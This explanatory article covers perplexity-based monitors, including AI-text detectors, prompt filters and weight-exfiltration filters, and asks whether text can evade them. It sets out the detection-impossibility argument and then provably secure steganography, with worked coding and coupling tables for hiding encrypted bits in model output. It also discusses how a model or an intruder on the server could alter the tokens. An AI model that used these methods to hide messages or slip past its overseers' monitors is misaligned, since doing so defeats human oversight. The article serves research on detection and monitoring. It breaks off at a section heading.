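# Can an AI model disguise its text from perplexity-based monitors?

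## What a perplexity monitor measures and who can alter the text it sees

A perplexity-based monitor measures how predictable a text is to a language model and raises an alarm when the measurement falls outside the range its operator expects. Perplexity is higher when the model gives lower probability to the words in the text. Teachers and online platforms use these monitors to find text that a chatbot wrote. AI developers have tried them as filters against manipulated prompts, and security researchers have proposed using them to check the data that leaves an AI company's servers.

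All of these uses depend on statistics that someone can change. A user can alter a chatbot's settings, an editor can rewrite its paragraphs, and an intruder on a server can swap one plausible word for another. A capable model might also change its own phrasing habits. Whether any of them can avoid detection depends on what the monitor computes, what the disguise has to hide, and which step in producing the text they control.

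### From probabilities to perplexity

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, a model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A program separate from the model, called the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking the output of AI services, points out that fixing the seed, the number from which the sampler derives its random choices, makes the draw deterministic, so the same logits and seed give the same token.

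A monitor runs the finished text through a scoring model and records the probability that the model assigns to each token in the text. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, measured in bits when the base is 2. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the scoring model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, which makes 7 bits in all and 1.75 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that mean, here about 3.4. On average the model's uncertainty was the same as if it had faced a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens at every step. For a text x of L tokens the general formula is

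$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

where the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Many papers use natural logarithms and powers of e instead, which leaves the perplexity unchanged.

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to score it, which is often not the model that wrote it. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), for example, scores every text with one small open model, whichever system wrote it. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a very improbable token. Nine tokens of 1 bit and one of 11 bits have the same mean, 2 bits, as ten tokens of 2 bits each. Some monitors therefore compute perplexity over short windows as well as over the whole text.

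### Correcting for the subject matter

Raw perplexity doesn't separate the writer's choice of words from the predictability of the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. Ask a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the answer will put "capybara" next to "astrophysicist", which is unsurprising given the request. But a monitor normally sees only the answer, and its scoring model assigns the pairing a very low probability, so the text looks human. Human text can also look machine-written if its content is predictable. After "1, 2, 3," the continuation "4, 5, 6" has very low perplexity whoever writes it.

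Their remedy, Binoculars, divides the surprisal of the text by a baseline for the same passage. The baseline, which they call cross-perplexity, comes from two closely related models with the same vocabulary. At each position it takes every token that one model considers possible, finds that token's surprisal under the other model, and averages these surprisals by the first model's probabilities:

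$$B(x) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(x)}{\log \mathrm{XPPL}_{M_1,M_2}(x)}$$

$$\log \mathrm{XPPL}_{M_1,M_2}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v} p_{M_1}(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log p_{M_2}(v \mid x_{<i})$$

An unusual subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect largely cancels out. The score then mainly measures how surprising the actual tokens were compared with a machine's choices at the same points. Hans and colleagues count a text as machine-written when the score falls below 0.901. Their GPT-4 passage about the capybara had a raw score well above the average for both human and machine text, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, meaning that its tokens were 73% as surprising as the baseline predicted.

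Fast-DetectGPT, the method of Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, makes a similar correction and adds a measure of spread. It succeeds an earlier detector, DetectGPT, which rewrote a passage about a hundred times and compared the probability of the original with that of the variants. Bao and colleagues keep the passage fixed and redraw each token separately from the model's probabilities at that position, typically 10,000 times, which costs only one run of the model. (An exact formula can replace even those draws.) The score is

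$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average log-probability of the redrawn versions and σ their standard deviation. The result counts how many standard deviations the real text lies above a typical redraw. In their experiments machine-written passages scored around 3 and human ones close to 0. Dividing by σ matters because a gap of a few bits means little where plausible tokens differ widely in probability, and a good deal where they hardly differ.

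The four-token text has a log-probability of −7 bits and a perplexity of 3.4 regardless of the baseline, but its detection scores depend heavily on the baseline. If redrawn versions average −10 bits with a standard deviation of 1.5, the Fast-DetectGPT score is 2, which suggests a machine wrote the text. If they average −7 bits, the score is 0, which suggests a human did. The Binoculars ratio would also change, from 0.7 against a baseline of 2.5 bits per token to 1 against a baseline of 1.75.

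Both methods were still in regular use in late 2026. *SPADE* (2026), a November paper on detecting AI text, runs them for comparison, using newer scoring models from the Llama and Qwen families as well as the older Falcon pair.

### Error rates and distances

A perplexity monitor flags a text when its score crosses a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal texts that the monitor flags by mistake, and the true positive rate is the share of target texts that it correctly flags. If the threshold is moved to catch more target texts, the monitor generally also flags more normal ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector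 more often scores the human text as more machine-like.

Bao and colleagues used this measure on text from five open models, with each model scoring its own output. Average log-probability, which is raw perplexity in another form, reached 0.87. Entropy, the model's expected surprisal at each position, reached 0.50, so it carried no information by itself. Fast-DetectGPT, whose numerator adds entropy to average log-probability as a correction, reached 0.99.

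A high AUROC can mislead because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no school or platform could tolerate. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC often had no correlation with how much AI text a detector catches when the false positive rate has to stay below 1%. They prefer to fix that rate at 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, and report that Binoculars still caught over 90% of the ChatGPT samples in their main tests at that rate.

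The chance that a flagged text is AI-written also depends on how common AI-written text is. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, so a flagged essay has only a 16% chance of being AI-written. If half the essays are AI-written, that chance rises to 95%.

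Error rates belong to a particular detector. The total variation distance and the KL divergence describe the texts themselves, or more exactly the two probability distributions from which the texts come. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions P and Q give to any one event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. KL divergence is the average of the log-likelihood ratio, log P/Q, over draws from P, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical:

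$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}|P(y)-Q(y)|, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose a writer has to choose between "big" and "large". The reference distribution, meaning the normal text that a monitor compares its input with, gives each word a probability of 0.5. If someone tilts the choice to 0.75 for "big" and 0.25 for "large", the total variation distance is 0.25. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the reference is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. KL divergence, unlike total variation distance, is not symmetric, and with the two distributions in the opposite order it is about 0.21 bits.

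Total variation distance (TV) limits how accurate any detector can be. Schnell explains that when both sources are equally likely beforehand, the smallest possible average error is ½(1 − TV). For a single word from the example, that is 37.5%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The usual way to reduce this error is to look at more words.

A perplexity monitor may detect much less than the best possible test could. If its scoring model gives "big" and "large" a probability of 0.5 each, both words have a surprisal of exactly 1 bit, and the average stays at 1 bit however often the text uses one instead of the other. A change in that ratio would therefore never show up in the perplexity score, though someone counting the words would eventually notice it.

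### What the monitor is for

A monitor that looks for machine authorship flags text that is too predictable. Examples include Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and Luminol-AIDetect, which shuffles the sentences of a text and compares the perplexity before and after. La Cava and Tagarelli report that the perplexities of machine-written texts vary less than those of human texts before the shuffling, and more after it. Monitors of this kind use human writing as their reference distribution.

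Other monitors flag text as abnormal when its perplexity is too high. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes an early filter of this kind for prompts. Some attacks on chatbots add a computer-generated string to a forbidden request to prevent a refusal, and many of these strings are gibberish with very high perplexity. The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Whether it measured the whole text or windows of ten tokens, the filter caught every string that the attack program produced and let all the plainly worded requests through. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers Google's examination of perplexity filters for its Gemini models, notes that such a filter can be expected to work only against attacks that people cannot read.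 It also notes that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity and so may cause false alarms.

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a 2024 post, proposes using the same filter to guard against theft of a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. A small language model would score everything that leaves the data center, and data that did not look like natural language would be blocked or trigger an alert. The operator can tolerate many false alarms in this use. A thief who could send only 100 megabytes a day past the filter would need 20,000 days to move 2 terabytes of weights.

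These two kinds of monitor flag opposite kinds of text. When Hans and colleagues fed Binoculars random sequences of tokens, the average score was about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human text, so Binoculars classed the noise as human with great confidence. This is correct for a detector of machine text, since a language model would almost never produce such a sequence, but an anomaly filter would flag it at once. To pass both monitors, text has to be surprising enough to look human but not so surprising that the anomaly filter flags it.

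A perplexity monitor can also do the narrower job of checking that output fits the model that supposedly produced it. Customers often buy access to a model through another company and cannot tell whether that company runs the right version. Karvonen and colleagues mention an evaluation of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in their use of software tools. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from appearing, so that Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English prompts. In the simplest check, the verifier runs the correct model over the text and averages the surprisal of its tokens. In a stricter check, the verifier also needs the seed, to work out which token the sampler should have drawn at each position.

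### Hiding the author and hiding a message

Someone may disguise a text to hide that a machine wrote it. They then have to make the text statistically less like the model's ordinary output and more like human writing. Researchers call this authorship obfuscation, a term that also covers hiding a human author's identity.

Steganography hides a secret message inside content that looks ordinary, which is a different aim from evading an authorship detector. A chatbot's answer is openly machine-written, so nobody gains anything by making it look human. Instead, the text has to stay as close as possible to what the model would have produced anyway. Text that achieves one aim may therefore fail at the other. For example, an answer full of human quirks would pass an authorship detector but stand out among the answers of a chatbot that never writes that way.

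The crudest way to send secret data through a model's answers is to choose tokens without regard to whether they are plausible. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculate in *Defending against model weight exfiltration*, a summary of their 2025 paper on stolen weights, that a token from a vocabulary of about 200,000 could carry about 17 bits if the sender could choose any token. The result would be gibberish, and they expect even a simple perplexity filter to catch it. Messages that use only plausible tokens carry far fewer bits per token but are harder to catch.

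### Who can change the statistics

A chatbot user controls the request and sometimes the sampler's settings. The best known setting is temperature, written T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. Other settings cut off unlikely tokens or penalize repetition. Sampler settings can change perplexity greatly. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) measured a mean perplexity of 2.64 for one small model at a temperature of 0.5 and 612 at 1.1, compared with 14 for human texts. Changing the request had less effect in tests by Hans and colleagues, who asked a model to write like a pirate and found that Binoculars missed only about 1% more of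 its texts.

A person, or a second language model told to paraphrase, can rewrite the text afterwards without access to the first model or its settings. The new version is no longer sampled from the first model's probabilities, so a check that relies on that sampling becomes unreliable, and an authorship detector has to account for the rewriter's writing habits.

Whoever runs the server has much finer control. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, start from the fact that the server holds the weights and runs the sampler. An intruder who controls the machine can see every probability and replace the token the sampler drew with a different one. The reader can't notice the swap, because both tokens make sense. Knowing the seed also helps the intruder, because it reveals which token the sampler would have drawn without interference.

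A model that only answers has less control over its text than a human writer does, because it supplies the probabilities and a sampler draws the tokens. If it gives "big" 0.6 and "large" 0.4, it cannot choose which word the sampler draws at a given point. It can, at least in principle, change the probabilities, for instance by putting 0.99 on "large", but a monitor could detect a long run of such tokens. Each has a surprisal of about 0.014 bits, so the run has a perplexity close to 1 when the same model scores it with the same prompt. An AI agent that can run programs or call another model could also revise its own drafts, which would give it the same control as a rewriter.

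### Four positions

There are two arguments that a model can disguise its text. The first is that as language models come closer to the distribution of human writing, the total variation distance between the two approaches zero, and the accuracy of every possible detector approaches chance. The second, from steganography, is that whoever controls how tokens are sampled can use the freedom natural language leaves to hide a message without changing the tokens' probabilities. A reader of the 2024 proposal for a perplexity filter objected on these grounds, and the reply was that the filter would still force the thief to send less information per token.

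Two positions favor the monitor. The first is that even a slightly imperfect disguise leaves a difference that becomes detectable with enough text. Schnell sees no contradiction between this and the argument from better models. That argument is about what happens as the distributions approach each other, while this one is about how much of the remaining gap can be detected with more evidence. The second position is that a verifier who knows the seed can rerun the model and compare the tokens one by one, rather than judge the text by its statistics alone. According to Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens match in honest operation, which leaves very little room to hide anything.

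## The case that better models leave nothing to detect

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that machine text becomes harder for any detector to identify as language models improve. Their argument rests on a theorem that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text limits a detector's accuracy, and on an empirical claim that this distance shrinks as models get better at imitating people. If both hold, ordinary progress in language models will remove the difference that a perplexity monitor measures, so a model will need no special trick to get past it.

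### A ceiling on every detector

A detector's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are probabilities of the same event, "the detector flags this text", under two different distributions, that of machine text and that of human text. Since TV is the largest difference between the two distributions on any event, the rates can't differ by more than that:

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \min(\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{TV},\ 1)$$

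The 1 is there because no rate can exceed 100%.

The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Write x for the false positive rate and t for TV. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at t when x is 0, climbs in a straight line until it reaches 1 at x = 1 − t, and stays there. The area under it is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \int_0^{1-t}(x+t)\,dx + \int_{1-t}^{1}1\,dx = \frac{(1-t)^2}{2} + t(1-t) + t = \frac{1}{2} + t - \frac{t^2}{2}$$

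With a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than chance. With a TV of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

When half the texts are machine-written, the average error is ½(FPR + 1 − TPR), so the same inequality sets the minimum error at ½(1 − TV). A detector that knew both distributions exactly would reach this minimum by always choosing the source more likely to produce a given text. Schnell explains that such a detector errs only when the text came from the less likely source, so its error is half the overlap between the distributions. The error would be zero only if the two sources could never produce the same text.

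| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Least average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% |
| 0.98 | 0.9998 | 1% |

Catching most machine text with few false alarms requires a large total variation (TV) distance between the distributions of human and machine text. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of machine text while flagging only 1% of human text requires a TV distance of at least 0.89.

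They also prove that no lower ceiling would hold in general. For any distribution of human text, they construct a machine that writes most texts as often as humans do but replaces the most likely ones with texts no human would write. A detector that ranks texts by how unlikely a human would be to write them then reaches the ceiling exactly. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to language, and *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) compares it to Le Cam's method, which statisticians use to prove that no test can reliably separate two similar sources.

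Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who work on watermarks for AI text, object that a model with a given seed and prompt can produce only one text, which a human is extremely unlikely to write exactly. Strictly speaking, the total variation distance is then almost 1 and the theorem doesn't limit detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector could exploit this only by predicting the sampler's choices, which isn't feasible when the seed is secret and random and the generator is cryptographically strong. They prove that the bound, with a negligible correction, holds for every detector that runs in a practical amount of time (formally, polynomial time). Their reply doesn't cover a verifier who has the seed.

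### Why the distance might shrink

The best reason to expect human and machine text to converge is the way language models learn. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of mostly human text, and the training lowers the average surprisal of that text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, note that this is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence of the human distribution H from the model's distribution M. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, connects the KL divergence to TV (using natural logarithms):

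$$\mathrm{TV}(H,M) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H\,\|\,M)}$$

If training drove the KL divergence between human and model text to zero, no detector would do better than chance. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) draws the strongest conclusion from this, treating convergence as the goal of training and detection as possible only until models approximate human writing closely enough.

KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a text, so a model must match human writing very closely on each token to keep the total small. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less on a 300-token passage, the divergence of the whole passage can be at most 0.02 nats, or about a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. A model could predict human text extremely well and still have a divergence far above that limit.

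Sadasivan and colleagues' evidence for shrinkage is now mostly of historical interest. Nobody can compute the TV of real text directly, because there are too many possible passages. They therefore began with an artificial language of three-token sequences in which each token depended only on the one before. They trained small neural networks of several sizes on 20,000 sequences and calculated the exact TV, which was smaller for larger networks.

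Next they compared the four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model family from 2019, with a collection of web text. To make the calculation manageable, they divided the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with the label of its group, and compared how often each sequence of labels occurred. The distance between the model's text and the web text shrank as model size increased, at every sequence length they tried. But this grouping discards most of the information in a text, which can reduce the distance between two distributions but never increase it. Sampling error aside, the GPT-2 figures are therefore only lower limits on the real distances, and they don't prove that the real distances shrank too.

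### Measurements from newer models

The error formula also implies that if a detector classifies equal numbers of human and machine texts with accuracy a, the TV must be at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 95%, for example, means a TV of at least 0.9.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from three generations in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*. They took 1,000 human texts, had each model write 1,000 texts, typically 150 to 300 words long, from matching prompts, and then asked every model to judge which texts were human. As judges, the 2026 models averaged 95.1% accuracy on the output of models from 2024–25 and 91.5% on the output of their own generation. The share of machine texts that they missed rose from 6.1% to 13.4%, in line with the trend that Sadasivan and colleagues predicted.

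The theorem, however, is about the best possible detector, and the best judge in the study lost little accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 99.2% across the 15 writers. On text from Claude Opus 4.7, where the judges as a group were least accurate, it scored 98.9%, which implies a TV of about 0.98 or more. The human texts came from a 2024 public benchmark, so newer judges may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate their scores. The judges also read the text instead of measuring its perplexity. Their success is evidence that a difference exists, but average surprisal may not reveal it.

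A single paragraph can be enough to detect LLM-generated text. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), classifiers reached 95.0% accuracy on British paragraphs and 97.2% on Swedish ones, with false positive rates of 6.2% and 4.3%. Those results also put the total variation distance (TV) at roughly 0.9 or higher.

### Training for usefulness

Companies that sell an assistant want it to give helpful answers, and care little whether it uses "big" and "large" as often as people do. So after pretraining, they train the model further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Researchers call the model before this stage a base model and the model after it an instruction-tuned model. Comparing the two shows how the extra training changes the text.

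Kang and colleagues made this comparison with pairs of models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model continued a conversation in place of the human user. If a model has learned the human distribution, it should assign real human replies about the same perplexity as its own. The base models came close to this. The instruction-tuned models assigned very low perplexity to their own replies and much higher perplexity to the human ones, and perplexity monitors rely on this difference to detect machine text.

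Kang and colleagues also used MAUVE, a measure that sorts texts into clusters of similar content and compares how human and machine texts spread across them. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, while instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower. A high MAUVE score is a weaker result than a small TV because two texts in the same cluster can still differ in wording.

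Commercial detectors respond to the same difference. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models continue a human-written opening sentence, then ran the continuations through GPTZero and Pangram. For text from the base version of Llama-3-8B, the average probability of human authorship was 96.7% on GPTZero and 98.8% on Pangram. For the instruction-tuned version, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%.

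The base-model figures are consistent with the impossibility argument but do not confirm it, because a detector can miss a difference it was not trained to find. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector that uses patterns of surprisal and was trained on the output of both base and further-trained models. It classified base-model text with 97.33% accuracy and made no errors on text from variants trained on human preferences or for extended reasoning. The data set contained only 600 texts, but the result suggests that base models evaded the commercial detectors because their text lacks a chatbot's habits, and that it still differs from human writing in other ways. Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that current detectors mostly track side effects of instruction tuning.

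Some of these habits are easy to count. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes Reinhart and colleagues' study of 66 grammatical and stylistic features. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the town in ruins", two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Llama's base models came closer to human text than their instruction-tuned versions did.

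Newer models aren't always closer to human writing, either. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with text from base models trained before 2023 and instruction-tuned models trained up to 2024. The newer models had a substantially narrower range of vocabulary and grammar, but because they also differed in training, the comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of training. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the oldest base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, did very well on a dimension of style where most of the other models failed.

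*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on five kinds of text, and none reproduced the human distribution of linguistic features, even when the prompt included up to three human examples. The premise that better models write more like people therefore fits pretraining much better than it fits the assistants people use. A developer or user who aimed for human-like text could get closer. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), further training on human tweets cut a purpose-built detector's accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points.

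### Whose writing the model resembles

The human distribution in the theorem can be everyone's writing or one person's, and the TV can be very different in the two cases. Suppose a thousand writers produce equally many texts, and a model perfectly imitates one of them, whose writing is unlike anyone else's. The TV between the model and that writer is 0, so no detector can tell them apart, but the TV between the model and human writing as a whole is 0.999. A detector that flags everything in the writer's style will catch all of the model's text with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but all the false positives will be that writer's texts.

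Sadasivan and colleagues argue that if a model's writing closely resembles that of some group of people, any detector must either miss much of the model's text or flag much of the group's. This is a serious problem for a school that may punish a student, but less so for a platform that only wants to estimate how much of its content is machine-written.

Today's models seem to write within a small part of the human range. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports an average distance of 0.30 between machine texts and 0.47 between human texts. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people. On a two-dimensional map of all the reviews, each model's reviews still formed their own cluster, and those from four of the models, including GPT 5.2 Pro, lay further from the human reviews than those from the other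 two. Such maps distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than a detector's error rate.

Variety among human writers is a problem for detectors too. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) relays the criticism that a single "monolithic" distribution of human language is unrealistic. Schnell warns that good separation between one group of writers and one model is weak evidence about untested pairs.

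The argument also weakens as texts get longer. The TV for a whole text is at least as large as for any part of it, because a detector can always ignore the rest, and a small difference that persists from token to token will usually push the TV toward 1 as the text grows. At a TV of 0.98, the theorem's upper limit on AUROC is 0.9998, which rules out almost nothing. A perplexity monitor may still score far below that limit, because the average perplexities of human and machine texts can overlap heavily even when the texts themselves hardly overlap.

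## The case from steganography that a hidden message need not change the statistics

Someone who only wants to hide a message doesn't need models that write more like humans. If everyone knows that a chatbot wrote the text, the sender only has to preserve the chatbot's own statistics, which can be done exactly. The sampler uses random numbers to choose each token, and an encrypted message looks just like random numbers. If the sender uses the encrypted message in place of the random numbers, the text carries the message while every token keeps its usual probability.

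### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the problem in 1983 as a story about two prisoners. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through messages that the warden reads. Encryption alone doesn't help, because the warden will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds anything in code. They have to hide that they are exchanging secrets at all.

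Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that a sender can hide a secret in some of the authentication bits, which prove who sent a message. If a message has 20 authentication bits and 8 of them carry the secret, 12 are left to prove that the message is genuine. The readable part stays the same, and finding the hidden channel can be as hard as attacking the cipher behind it. In text from a language model, the sender uses the sampler's randomness instead of authentication bits, and an ordinary reader doesn't need that randomness.

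### Two definitions of an undetectable message

In 1998 Christian Cachin turned the story into a measurement. His warden knows the exact distribution of ordinary messages, called covertext, and compares it with the distribution of messages that carry a secret, called stegotext. If C is the distribution of covertext and S that of stegotext, a scheme is ε-secure when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C\,\|\,S) < \varepsilon$$

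and perfectly secure when the divergence is zero. The two distributions are then identical, so the best possible detector does no better than a coin toss. As Wang and Moulin put it in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, no statistical test can reliably detect the message. It makes no difference whether the test relies on perplexity, word counts or a human reader, or how much text it covers.

A small positive ε gives a weaker guarantee, but the total variation distance is still small by Pinsker's inequality, so no detector can do much better than guessing.

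Perfect security holds even against a warden with unlimited computing power. In practice senders use short keys, which such a warden could find by trying them all, so most modern schemes aim for a more modest standard. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn set it out in *Provably Secure Steganography*, a conference paper from 2002, as a game. The warden first draws as many ordinary messages as it likes. It then submits secrets of its own choosing to a machine that either hides them in text or ignores them and returns ordinary text of the same length. The warden knows the whole scheme except the key, and it has to guess which machine it is dealing with. Its advantage is

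$$\mathrm{Adv}(W) = \left|\Pr[W \text{ answers "hidden"} \mid \text{stegotext}] - \Pr[W \text{ answers "hidden"} \mid \text{covertext}]\right|$$

A warden that labels 51% of the stegotexts and 50% of the covertexts "hidden" has an advantage of 0.01. The scheme is secure if the advantage of every warden that runs in practical time shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows. A perplexity monitor is one of these wardens, since computing the score takes only one run of a model.

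Hopper and colleagues prove that such schemes exist if and only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, so if hiding messages in this sense were impossible, ordinary encryption with a short secret key would be too.

In the proof's construction, the sender draws candidates for the next piece of text from the ordinary source until a function that depends on the key maps one to the next secret bit. The function's values look random to anyone without the key, so the chosen pieces look like ordinary draws. Each piece carries at most one bit, and every possible piece must have a probability below one half.

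Hopper and colleagues call the source of these draws the weakest point of their constructions. A human source may not be able to write several independent versions of the same passage, and a real warden could exploit that. A language model removes this difficulty because anyone who runs it can restart it from the same point as often as necessary.

### A choice among three words

A small example shows how the statistics can stay exactly the same. Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 1/2 for "big", 1/4 for "large" and 1/4 for "huge". The sender encrypts the message, which turns it into a string of bits that looks like a series of fair coin flips, and then picks words by this code:

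| Next encrypted bits | Chance that they come next | Word | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | "big" | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/4 | "large" | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/4 | "huge" | 1/4 |

If the model offers the same choice four times, the bits 011100 become "big", "huge", "large", "big". A reader who has the code turns the words back into bits and decrypts them. No word's bits are the beginning of another word's bits, so the reader always knows where each word's bits end.

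The words appear exactly as often as they would without a message, so their average surprisal is still 1.5 bits and the perplexity is still about 2.8. Any other test on the text gives the same distribution of results with or without the message. Each word's code has as many bits as the word's surprisal, so the text carries an average of 1.5 hidden bits per word.

Encryption is essential. If the sender used a raw message in which each bit independently had a 70% chance of being 0, "big" would appear 70% of the time, "large" 21% and "huge" 9%. The average surprisal would fall to 1.3 bits, and Cachin's divergence would be about 0.19 bits per word. A monitor could detect that difference in a fairly short text.

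### Perfect security as a coupling

The code matches the three probabilities exactly because each is a power of one half. Real token probabilities rarely are, and using such a code for them distorts the text. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, give an example in which "coli" is almost certain to be the next token. A code of the same type gives "coli" the single bit 0, so it appears only about half the time. Improbable tokens replace it the rest of the time, and a perplexity monitor is good at finding those.

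Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, describe all the ways to avoid such distortion. Their central concept is a coupling, a table of joint probabilities for two random quantities whose rows and columns add up to distributions fixed in advance. Here the rows are the possible encrypted bits and the columns are the possible words. Suppose the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sender wants to hide one bit:

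| | "big" | "large" | "huge" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hidden bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

To send a 0, the sender always writes "big". To send a 1, the sender chooses at random within the second row, which gives "big" 20% of the time, "large" 60% and "huge" 20%. Encrypted bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so each word appears with the probability the model assigns it, as the column totals show.

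Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it corresponds to a coupling. As just shown, a coupling gives perfect security because its columns add up to the model's distribution, so the text has that distribution. Conversely, any perfectly secure scheme defines a table of how often each string of encrypted bits occurs with each text. The rows add up to the distribution of encrypted bits, and perfect security means that the columns add up to the distribution of ordinary text, so the table is a coupling.

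Some couplings are useless. If the sender ignored the bit and chose the word at random, the totals would still be right but the text would carry no message. The amount that it carries is the mutual information between the encrypted bits X and the text S:

$$I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) - H(X,S)$$

where H is entropy, or average surprisal. Perfect security fixes H(X) and H(S), so the sender carries the most information by making the joint entropy H(X,S) as small as possible. This is the paper's second theorem: among perfectly secure schemes, the most efficient are the minimum entropy couplings. In the table the three entropies are 1, 1.30 and 1.69 bits, so the word carries 0.61 bits on average. "Large" and "huge" tell the reader that the bit was 1, while "big" leaves a one-in-six chance that it was. Later words can settle the doubt.

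Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. But *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) cites a fast approximation that comes within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. Its output is still a coupling, so security remains perfect and the approximation reduces only how much hidden information the text carries.

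Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their scheme by hiding random 80-bit messages in the output of GPT-2 and of models that generate speech and images. The measured divergence from ordinary output was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude higher in the realistic settings. In its slowest version, the new scheme also hid more bits per token than any of them.

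### Rates and speeds in 2025 and 2026

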